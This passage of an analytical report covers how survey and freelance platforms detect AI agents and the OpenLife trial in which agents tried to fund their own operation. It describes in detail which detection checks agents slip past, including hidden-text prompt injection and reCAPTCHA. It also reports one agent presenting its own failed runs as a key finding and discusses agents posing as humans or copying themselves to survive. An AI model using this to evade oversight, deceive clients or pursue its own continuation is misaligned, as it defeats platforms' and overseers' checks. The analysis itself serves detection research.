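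The costs matter because researchers had relied on expense to deter agents. Human participants earned £0.75 for this survey. Once somebody had bought and set up the computer, the open agents cost only electricity to run, and they took five to ten minutes. By contrast, the expert's agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught cost more than six times what their survey paid. Rilla and colleagues did not tune any of their agents against the checks. No agent in these two studies was both cheap and undetected. That is somewhat reassuring, but the models in the table were already modest ones in early 2026, and there is little reason to expect cheap agents to remain detectable.

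### Hidden instructions and page structure

A web page's code can contain text or buttons that the browser never displays, so a page can include instructions that people don't see. An agent that reads the code may follow these instructions, but one that looks at the displayed page, as a person does, may never encounter them.

That is roughly the pattern in the table. The five open and mixed agents, which could only read code, obeyed the best hidden instruction on every run, while the closed agents, which could also see the page, never did. But Rilla and colleagues planted six hidden instructions, and the other five caught only one run in total. The hidden text that Martherus and colleagues used didn't affect Operator, whereas Zhang and colleagues found hidden instructions to be among their best tests. A researcher therefore can't assume a hidden instruction works without trying it on current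 agents.

Page code can also reveal the answers. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a survey with an attention check that asked respondents to choose the correct one of two pictures. They gave it to agents using three small open-weight models that could not process images. Across 600 attempts, the agents passed the check every time they finished the survey, by relying on labels and file names that described what the pictures showed.

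Panda and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels. The agents still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the attention check fell toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But a model that could process images kept passing the attention check and lost much less accuracy on the other picture questions. Two other image models never finished the survey, mostly because they could not plan the steps needed to get through its pages. All of these models were small enough to run on one ordinary machine, so better ones would probably finish more often.

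Meaningless labels also shut out blind respondents, who rely on software that reads picture descriptions aloud.

### Hard questions and visual puzzles

A "reverse shibboleth" is a question that an LLM can answer and most people can't. Martherus and colleagues used one that asked for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language. Operator wrote a correct program 97 times out of 100 and answered two other such questions correctly every time.

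The test fails if the agent pretends it can't do the task. Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. He had refined its instructions on questions of this kind, so this is weaker evidence than the attention-check result, but it shows that an agent can do this. In Prolific's trial, the correct response was "I don't know", and several agents gave it more often than people did. The questions flagged 47% of agent runs and, wrongly, 31% of people.

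A question in several parts worked much better for Zhang and colleagues. It was their second most effective test, and together with their typing test it flagged only 1.4% of the people who took the survey in person. That share would probably be higher at home, where people can look up the answers.

Some signs of an agent appear only across many responses. When Martherus and colleagues asked for a ZIP code, more than 80% of Operator's answers were one of three famous ones, such as 90210 in Beverly Hills. A real resident could give one of these answers, but a batch full of them would be hard to explain. Westwood's agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

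Visual puzzles take the opposite approach, since they are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Prolific's trial used three, based on optical illusions and a moving object. No agent passed all three, but 29% of the people also failed at least one. Rilla and colleagues used an easier puzzle, a plain drawing of a duck in the style of the duck-rabbit illusion. Agents failed if they claimed to see the illusion, and two of the nine never made that claim.

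The moving-image test in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) seems easier for people. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 found the hidden value, in about 11 seconds on average. This shows that the test is easy for people, but it also needs to be hard for agents. Movement may still be difficult for them. An eating-disorders laboratory reports in *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026) that ChatGPT's agent did not handle video tasks and online games the way people do.

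### Typing and mouse records

Other tests examine how the answers were entered rather than their content. Zhang and colleagues flagged unusually fast or uniform typing, answers with too few keystrokes, and pasting that did not resemble human habits, while making allowance for people who use autocomplete. This was their best single test. It flagged none of the 211 people who took the survey in person, and it caught every unassisted agent except the one built with full knowledge of the tests.

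Typing records work well for detecting agents because they mostly reflect the framework that operates the page, which is designed to complete tasks rather than to type like a person. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically make the typing look human. In the survey by Rilla and colleagues, GPT Agent and Comet pasted text on every run, contrary to their instructions. Manus typically spent a tenth of a second or less in four of the five association boxes.

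The open agents, which spent about three seconds in each box, were closer to human timing than the closed agents. Speed alone is therefore a poor test, and an agent may even be slower than a person. Martherus and colleagues noticed that Operator took an average of 6.6 minutes to finish a survey that they themselves completed in about 2.5.

Typing tests are less reliable when a person and an agent share the work, as the assisted runs of ChatGPT Atlas showed. They can also misclassify a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer as an agent.

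Mouse movements also separate agents from people. In Prolific's trial, people made about 85 movements per page and most agents made between 6 and 10. A test based on mouse movements caught 94% of agent runs and wrongly flagged 4% of people. Gordon cautions that the cutoff would need adjusting for every survey, since a shorter page needs fewer movements. The test also has no mouse movements to measure when people answer on phones.

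CloudResearch detects agents by comparing mouse and typing records with a large library of human behavior. In *The "Existential Threat" of AI Agents to Survey Research*, Litman (2026) reports that the system caught over 99% of agents in blind tests and flagged under 1% of people. Litman's company, CloudResearch, sells the system, so the contest he announced in the same talk may be more informative than these figures. Organizers mix 500 verified people with 500 agent runs, and a team from MIT keeps the record of which are which and publishes both error rates. CloudResearch offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that evades its detection.

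### Devices, networks and traffic services

A website can see a visitor's internet address and many details of the browser and device. All of Operator's sessions came from a narrow band of data center addresses, which few people use to take surveys, and their device settings were nearly identical. Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that checks of this kind are far harder to fool than survey questions and are close to 100% effective.

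That may be true of commercial agents that run on their developer's servers, but it is less obviously true of the open agents in the table, which ran on a researcher's own computer. Those agents have an ordinary network address, so the platform has to look for anomalies in the browser or the behavior. Address checks also produce false alarms, because some people connect through an employer or a privacy service.

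Many websites rely on a traffic-screening service such as Cloudflare to detect agents. Cloudflare stopped none of the nine agents in Rilla and colleagues' study. However, they had dropped another agent, Skyvern, after Cloudflare stopped it, so that result partly reflects how they chose the agents.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each session from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), and each website chooses its own threshold for passing. Rilla and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or below as a failure, and most of their agents usually passed. In Prolific's trial the agents averaged 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would presumably have missed many of them too. With a threshold of 0.9, reCAPTCHA caught 96% of the agent runs and wrongly flagged 7% of people. Much of the disagreement about whether reCAPTCHA detects agents may come from researchers using different thresholds.

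Most websites don't block automated browsers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites with four kinds of automated browser. Of these sites, 15.2% blocked the most recognizable kind, and about 7% blocked each of the others. These were plain browsers that researchers use to study the web, not AI agents, but an agent would encounter the same defenses.

Blocking agents is also becoming harder to justify as more customers use them to shop or search. Once a site lets agents in, other software has a reason to imitate them. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace where bots disguised as AI agents made 414,210 visits to test stolen passwords. It also describes a genuine AI agent that passed as an ordinary desktop browser.

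### Free text

Rilla and colleagues conclude that written answers separate agents from people best. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then compared the average for people with the average for each agent, using this distance:

$$D = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2}$$

Here $g_1$ is the gap between the human and agent averages for the first number in the list, measured in standard deviations across all respondents. The other gaps, up to $g_d$, are defined the same way for the remaining numbers, and $d$ is the length of the list. The median distance was 21.1 for the open agents, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the closed ones. Distances for timing and ratings were much smaller.

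This comparison favors free text because $d$ is 1,024 for text but only 1 for a measure such as total time. If people and agents differed by the same amount on every number, the distance for text would be $\sqrt{1024}$, or 32, times as large. Dividing by 32 gives a typical gap of 0.66 standard deviations per number for the open agents and 0.50 for the closed ones, which is noticeable but not enormous. The gap is more than chance, since the average of 40 people picked at random would typically be about 5 from the human average before dividing by 32. Many small gaps can also be combined into a good test. But the distance between two averages doesn't show how many individual agents a test would catch.

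Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, measured how well text reveals whether an individual respondent is an AI, and their results are less encouraging. They took human answers from three surveys conducted before 2020, when LLMs were not widely available, and generated AI answers to the same questions. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When an LLM wrote answers from the question alone, the best existing detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93. When an agent imitated a particular person's writing style throughout the survey, most scored between 0.5 and 0.65.

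Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Compared with people, their agents filled in more optional questions, gave answers of more similar length, rarely wrote just a word or two, and kept slightly closer to the question. A detector based on these patterns raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, it caught 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors.

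The two studies are compatible because Rilla and colleagues gave their agents little more than an age and a sex, while Wang and colleagues gave theirs a detailed description of a real respondent. Free text seems to be a good way to catch agents set up with little effort, but not careful imitations.

Prolific's detector for AI-written text also does not cover closed questions, such as multiple choice. Sehgal and colleagues found that half of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions on the platform involved such questions.

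### Prolific's perfect score

The most impressive result in Prolific's trial came from the company's own bot check, which looks for signs of automated software as a participant takes a survey. Five agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and one that Prolific's engineers designed to avoid detection) each completed the survey 25 times. According to Retraction Watch, the check caught all 125 agent runs and flagged none of the 124 human surveys.

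A check with a nonzero error rate can still make no errors in a sample of this size. If the check missed a fraction $e$ of agent runs, the chance of catching 125 in a row would be $(1-e)^{125}$. This chance falls to 5% when $e$ is about 2.4%, so a true miss rate of up to about 2.4% is consistent with the result. The same applies to false positives.

For the agents, even that is too optimistic, because 25 runs by one agent are not 25 independent tests. An agent that uses the same browser in the same way will probably either fail every time or pass every time, as several did in the table above. If each agent counts as one test, the sample is five. Solving $(1-e)^5 = 0.05$ gives $e \approx 45\%$, so the trial cannot rule out that nearly half of all *types* of agent would get through. The five agents were also not a random sample of types.

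The result for people is more reliable. The participants had some of the highest approval ratings on Prolific, and less experienced workers might trigger more false alarms. But when Gordon and colleagues later used the same tool on thousands of respondents, it flagged at most 1% of them on nearly every platform, so its false-positive rate in ordinary use is probably below 1%.

The miss rate has no such backing, and Prolific's money-back guarantee doesn't provide any. Under the terms in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific pays out only when its own bot check flags a submission, so it pays nothing for an agent that the check misses.

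Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against the check. Testing by an independent group with access to the tool and a wide range of agents would settle more than further articles would. The dispute over access is the main reason to treat the perfect score with caution. Passing the check would not prove that an agent could last on the platform, as Rothschild and colleagues emphasize.

### What a flag means for an honest worker

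Suppose that 1% of respondents are agents, and that a test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2.4% of people, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured in person. Among 10,000 respondents, the test would catch 95 of the 100 agents and wrongly flag about 238 of the 9,900 people. Only 95 of the 333 flagged respondents, or 29%, would be agents.

In the notation of the previous section, where $p$ is the true share of agents, $s$ the share of them caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged respondent is an agent is

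$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The answer depends heavily on $p$, which nobody knows precisely.

| True share of agents | Agents flagged per 10,000 | People flagged per 10,000 | Share of flags that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 240 | 4% |
| 1% | 95 | 238 | 29% |
| 10% | 950 | 216 | 81% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 144 | 96% |

A flag from this test would have been fairly strong evidence of an agent on a site where 40% of respondents were agents, but on a well-run survey panel the flagged respondent is probably a person. For 90% of flags to be correct when 1% of respondents are agents, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 940. Samples of 211 and 124 people are far too small to establish an error rate that low.

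A wrongly flagged worker can face severe consequences. Gordon lists permanent exclusion, loss of earnings and blacklisting across platforms as the penalties for detection, and presents them as a deterrent. They deter fraud only if they fall mostly on people who commit it. In the records Sehgal and colleagues examined, workers had made about 1,750 submissions each. If every study had used a test with a 2.4% false-positive rate, an average honest worker would have been wrongly flagged about 42 times.

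The mistakes would probably also affect some people more than others. Someone who dictates answers, types unusually or has poor eyesight may fail the same test repeatedly. Westwood warns that harder questions may filter out people with less education and non-native speakers.

Adding more tests can increase the number of people wrongly flagged. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found no single method that reliably solves the problem, and nearly everyone in this field recommends combining several. But if a survey has sixteen checks, and each wrongly flags 1% of people independently of the others, about 15% of people will fail at least one. Requiring two failures would produce far fewer false alarms but would miss agents that fail only one check.

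Researchers can drop a suspicious response from their data and still pay for it, since wrongly discarding an answer does much less harm than wrongly withholding a wage. But this means agents get paid too. The platform can address that problem better because it can see an account's whole history. The detector built by Wang and colleagues catches 27.7% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. If a platform applied it to 20 surveys and investigated any account with four or more flags, it would investigate about 85% of agents and under 2% of people.

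This calculation is optimistic because it treats each survey as an independent test, when a person who writes oddly in one survey will write oddly in others too. It still shows why accumulating evidence is more promising than perfecting a single test, particularly against an agent that has to keep using the same account to earn money. Some innocent people will look suspicious even over a long record, so it makes sense to have somebody review an account before closing it.

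### Why the tests don't suit freelance work

Almost any sign of an agent on a survey panel indicates a problem, but freelance clients often allow AI, and some expect it. A translator may correct a first draft produced by an LLM, and a programmer may have a coding agent write most of a website. Text analysis would correctly detect AI use in both cases, but the client would have no reason to object.

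A freelance platform also sees less of the work than a survey site does. A survey respondent types every answer on a page that can record it, while a freelancer usually works elsewhere and uploads a finished file, so the platform has no keystrokes to examine. A hidden instruction in the client's brief would also catch an honest freelancer who pasted the brief into a chatbot.

Freelance projects are also hard to compare with each other. Wang and colleagues' detector needs at least a few answers to the same survey from known humans. It did worse when they used human answers from a different survey, and as they removed written questions. For a one-off logo or business plan, there is no set of human responses to the same brief to compare against.

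Records of log-ins, messages and devices are still available and could reveal that software is operating an account around the clock. That wouldn't rule out a person behind the account, because a freelancer might have an agent watch for new jobs and reply to clients overnight. On a freelance marketplace, it is more useful to know whether a person is answerable for the account than whether a machine did the work, which is what the tests were designed to find out.

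## Judging whether an agent can find and finish paid work

An agent that passes every test for automation still earns nothing until somebody hires it and accepts its work. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. In benchmarks, they give an agent a complete job description and judge what it produces. In field trials, they give it accounts and some money and leave it to find an income. By July 2026, the best agent tested could complete about one in six real freelance projects, but six agents that spent about twelve weeks trying to support themselves earned almost nothing.

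### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a test of freelance ability. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it by recruiting 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and buying samples of their past work, mostly for well under $200 each. They added some projects from other sources and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240 in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis.

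Each project consists of a written brief, any files the worker needed, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

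The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad, which makes agreement easy. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliably people judge close cases, which become more common as agents improve.

When the index launched in October 2025, Manus was the best agent, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, at the prices the professionals had charged.

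Evaluators judged 45.6% of all the agents' work to be poor in quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. They also found technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files, in 17.6%. A common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

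### The 2026 scores

The index's developers published results for three newer models in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The previous best was 4.2%. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still ranked Fable 5 first in late July.

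Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The small sample adds more uncertainty than the missing projects do, since a score of 16.1% on 218 projects is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

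All of these scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best rate today is probably higher.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better working conditions as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. In the July tests, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents in those tests had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if they needed one, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

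These conditions make sense for measuring a model's best performance, but an ownerless agent would have to pay for such a setup out of its earnings, and $150 is most of what the median project paid.

### Choosing jobs and checking the work

An agent looking for income could choose its projects, and if it stuck to work that models do well, its success rate could be far above 15.8%. Short jobs aren't necessarily the safest choice, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on projects that take professionals a long time as on quick ones, and perhaps slightly better. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

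Being selective about jobs matters a lot for a new account, which has to build a reputation. If an agent completes 15.8% of its jobs and the results are independent, its chance of completing its first five is about 1 in 10,000. If it takes only a type of job that it completes 90% of the time, the chance is 59%.

The agent would also need to notice when its own work is bad, and models don't seem to be good at this. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The developers adjusted the judge until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as the human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. This means the human evaluators rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at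 least 56%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model that didn't match it. Someone had to open the 3D file to detect the mismatch. A company that uses agents can have an employee do that, but an ownerless agent could rely only on its own checks, or another AI's, before sending the work to a client.

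Real clients could be easier or harder to satisfy than the evaluators. They might accept work that loses the comparison with a professional's version, because they don't have that version to look at. But they also have to use the work, which may reveal mistakes that the evaluators missed in an average of 11.4 minutes per project. Someone who orders a floor plan, for example, may find a mistake when a builder arrives to work from it.

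Real jobs also tend to be messier than the index's projects. The professionals who had done the projects supplied the briefs, and the index's developers checked that nothing necessary was missing and excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two other benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish.

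The index doesn't measure whether an agent could get hired, either. The freelancers who supplied projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average and earned about $23,000 on Upwork. Even if an agent matched their work perfectly, that wouldn't show it could have won the same jobs from a new account with no reviews.

### Office work and software

Agents score much higher on some other tests of professional work than on the Remote Labor Index. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. In late September 2026 Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5%, and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, more than four times Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.1 is a newer version, but the type of work probably explains more of the gap. The Mercor tasks use ordinary office software, while many freelance projects involve 3D models,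 video or other work that an agent can check only by looking or listening.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models office work from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standards that apply to Epoch's employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

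Some mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

However, "every single task" leaves out making basic charts, which Hong and colleagues had removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Newer models have not changed the overall result much. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a test in November 2026 of those two models and four others, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees.

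Freelance clients may care less about house style than Epoch does, but they do not usually pay 65% of the price for work that meets 65% of the requirements. Agents can earn money from small, well-defined jobs like the charts, which they finish completely, long before they can replace an employee.

Software offers many such jobs. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In September 2026, testers at Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". This enthusiastic early impression isn't a measurement, but it fits METR's finding that agents could already complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks.

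*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a smaller example. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing so. Given only that request, the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked with them.

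The Remote Labor Index probably understates how much of this work agents could do, because it excludes back-end development, the programming that users of a website or app never see. Evaluators could not easily judge back-end work on the index's web-based platform. Software would be a good starting point for an agent looking for freelance work, because the agent can test much of its code by running it and clients may already expect freelancers to use AI.

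### The OpenLife trial

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could support themselves in the real world. The researchers study artificial life, which attempts to reproduce features of living things in software and other media, and they wanted agents that would act to keep themselves going, as organisms do. They gave their six agents no other task. The trial had run for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026 and was still running when they published.

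Two of the six agents, sami and uro, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two others, liv and ne, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one called me ran on GPT-5.4. The last, nyx, used Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model running on a local computer. All six used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to messaging services and tools and wakes it at regular intervals. Masumori and colleagues added a long-term memory and background processes that suggested actions, reviewed past results and built missing tools.

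Each agent started with $600. Every use of a model reduced the balance, and an agent that ran out of money would stop. Early on, the agent sami woke every five minutes, which cost a few cents each time, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up overnight and going back to sleep. The researchers then lengthened the interval.

People created the agents' accounts, so the agents didn't have to get past any sign-up checks themselves. People also repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. Masumori and colleagues saw no alternative, because an agent cannot currently obtain an identity, a wallet or any standing by itself.

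None of the agents earned enough to keep going before its balance ran out. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. One freelance job at the Remote Labor Index's median price of $200 would have covered nearly two weeks of the allowance.

The first independent income came from a book of sami's essays, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, which sami compiled around day 79 and put on sale through a payment platform. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, and sami noticed the sale about a day later.

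The six agents produced a lot of work, but there was very little demand for it. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, sami wrote a blog and a small game, and all six posted publicly on X. Their mass posting drew few responses and was at one point called "slop". Services blocked their attempts to make money, and log-ins kept failing while budgets shrank. The agents responded by posting less, choosing platforms that suited them better and trying to build relationships.

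The agents were also easy to mislead. liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. This did no serious harm, and the agents later began recording how far they trusted each contact. But an agent with savings and no owner would be an attractive target for thieves, and it would struggle to report a theft to the police.

### Why the agents earned so little

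Masumori and colleagues give an internal cause and an external one. Internally, the agents' software was not yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned. The models could competently solve problems they were given, but were much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. Externally, agents have almost no way to earn money online, because sign-up forms, phone verification and CAPTCHAs are all built for human users. The researchers think that improvements to the agents' software narrowed the internal gap but that the external one remained.

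The trial cannot really show whether the poor results came from the agents or the market, because the researchers kept changing the software throughout and had no human comparison. A person who started with $600, no reputation and a plan to write essays might also earn very little in twelve weeks. If people in the same position did just as badly, the results would be better evidence about the market than about agents.

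The agents' instructions are a third possible cause. OpenClaw's standard text included an instruction not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking", and the researchers did not remove it until late April. For roughly the first month, then, agents that were supposed to support themselves had instructions not to acquire resources. The allowance started only about two weeks after the removal, so there was little time to test whether the agents could earn a living with neither the instruction nor the allowance.

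After the change, the agents did much more on their own initiative, though the researchers made several other changes around the same time. The agents still didn't earn enough to live on, so the old instructions can't fully explain the early failure. But they do make that failure weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Two accounts of sami's income

Shortly before its book sold, sami published its own account, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, under the name samiopenlife. The post attributes the $50 to one contract in the second week, for which sami built a "Mention Guardian Bot" for an early client. Sami had earned nothing since.

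The post doesn't include the $5 sale because that happened six days later. The researchers' paper leaves out the $50, and the reason is less clear. Masumori and colleagues call the book sale the first income that an agent earned by itself, "outside any task assigned by us". The simplest explanation is that the researchers had arranged the earlier job, or at least didn't consider it independent, but this is a guess because neither account names the client. The post could also be wrong, since sami was relying on its stored memory of events nine or ten weeks earlier.

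If both accounts are correct, sami earned $55 in 85 days, of which only the $5 clearly came from a stranger.

The two accounts of spending are harder to reconcile. The post's $2,370 looks like 79 days multiplied by $30 a day rather than a record of actual spending, and the $30 daily budget appears nowhere in the paper. On the paper's figures, the starting $600 plus $15 a day from May 9 would come to roughly $1,100 by day 79. With either total, the $50 covered less than 5% of sami's costs.

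The post is more useful for its list of places where sami tried to earn an income. Two sites where programmers publish articles, dev.to and Zenn, banned or suspended its accounts without giving a reason. A third, Qiita, limited sami's use so tightly that posting became impractical. The other two were marketplaces for agents, and by about day 40 none of the five was working.

The list doesn't include Upwork, Fiverr or any other marketplace where people normally hire freelancers, or any microtask platforms or survey panels. Most of sami's effort went into writing for an audience, which is a hard way for anyone to make money. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what an agent could earn on ordinary labor platforms. Its one client paid for software, which may be relevant.

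### Marketplaces that admit agents

sami got no work from either of the two agent marketplaces it tried, even though being an AI shouldn't count against a seller there. It bid for several jobs on NEAR Agent Market and lost every time. It also listed its services on ClawGig but got no jobs. Another OpenLife agent found that a different gig marketplace was a scam and warned the rest.

samiopenlife blames the lost bids on the marketplace, which did not seem to be matching agents with much work. That is plausible, but the bids may also have been poor. The post doesn't say how many there were, what sami charged or who won the jobs instead.

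Many sellers find buyers through the x402 payment protocol, but the average seller took in only about $7.60 in the 30 days that Jin and colleagues counted. By that standard, sami's $55 in 85 days, or about $19 every 30 days, was quite good.

A few sellers could still earn a good living even with an average this low. Some sellers could be self-supporting agents, but the payment records alone aren't enough to identify them. The records don't show whether a wallet belongs to an agent, an ordinary program or a company that charges other software for data, and they don't include anyone's costs.

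An agent that already had some income could also use RentAHuman to hire a person for tasks it can't do itself, such as phoning a client. However, few of the completed offers there showed any worker.

### Winning clients without a track record

Recent changes on Upwork may have made it slightly easier for an unknown seller to find work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

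Siddiq and Zhang measured how well facts about freelancers predicted whom clients would hire. In the types of work most exposed to LLMs, the combined predictive power of profiles, education, job history and client ratings fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT appeared. The posted hourly rate became a better predictor, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

This should help an agent, which has no education or job history but can offer a low price. The effect is small, though, because a good record keeps most of its predictive power after a 7.8% fall. Total demand in these types of work also fell by about 7%, so sellers were competing for fewer jobs.

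The study also has little data on complete newcomers. Its freelancers completed about 46 contracts each on average, so nearly all of them had found clients before. The data would not include someone who joined Upwork, sent out fifty proposals and gave up without a contract, which is the most likely outcome for a badly run agent.

A freelancer who uses an agent to do the work can charge as little as an agent without an owner, and also has a real identity, can talk to clients and can fix mistakes. Ownerless agents would have to compete with more of these freelancers as this way of working spreads.

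### What newer models might change

The models in the OpenLife trial were not the best available even in June 2026, and several generations have appeared since, including some models that are much better at operating websites and desktop programs. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms and update customer records. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

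This should reduce some of the failures that stopped the OpenLife agents, such as repeated log-in trouble. It doesn't help when a site bans agents or a client doesn't want one.

Newer models also seem better at working out what to sell. In November 2026 Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning before the projects went out to bid. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

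This plan is a far better commercial idea than a book of essays about being an AI, because it identifies customers who might make money from the product. Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced it. If OpenLife's internal problem was that the agents could not find a problem worth solving, newer models may have partly fixed that.

The business earned no income, however. Fable had begun to schedule the work and asked for permission to send records requests to local governments. Mollick then told it to make only a demonstration, because he worried it would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success. Mollick doubted it could handle all the sales and marketing, and some of the infrastructure it expected to set up easily did not exist yet. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business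 by adding a few hours of human work a week.

Those few hours of human work matter more to an ownerless agent than to Mollick. A person with an agent can treat them as a part-time job, but an ownerless agent would have to pay someone or do without, and it is not clear that it would know which help it needed.

So far, agents have been better at doing work than at finding someone to pay for it. Fable 5 could produce acceptable work on about 16% of freelance projects, while sami, which ran on an older model, sold one piece of software and one book. I expect this gap to narrow more slowly than models improve, because it depends partly on whether people are willing to deal with an agent.

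### Successes that nobody would report

The OpenLife agents were open about being AI. sami's book had "AI" in its title, and sami asked readers in a post to buy its essays to keep an AI agent running. This probably attracted some curious buyers and put off many ordinary clients. An agent that hid what it was might find work more easily, though a client's request for a video call could expose it. The trial did not test this, because its agents did not try to pass as human freelancers.

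An agent that quietly earned money would also be missing from the public record. Someone whose agent earns a steady income on a platform that forbids agents has good reason not to disclose it, and an agent with no owner has nobody to report its earnings. Researchers can publish a paper even if their agent earns only $5. The known cases are therefore likely to be less successful than the unknown ones, though nobody can say by how much, or whether any unknown ones exist.

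Six failures are also too few to rule out occasional success. If each agent had an independent 39% chance of supporting itself, all six would still fail about 5% of the time. These agents shared the same software and often talked to each other, so they provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

The risk depends more on the best agent than on the average one, because an agent that earns enough to cover its costs will keep running and may be able to pay for copies, while the others stop. If only 1% of agents could support themselves, somebody who launched 300 independent ones would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one that could. Giving each agent OpenLife's starting balance of $600 would cost $180,000.

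## Checking who holds the account

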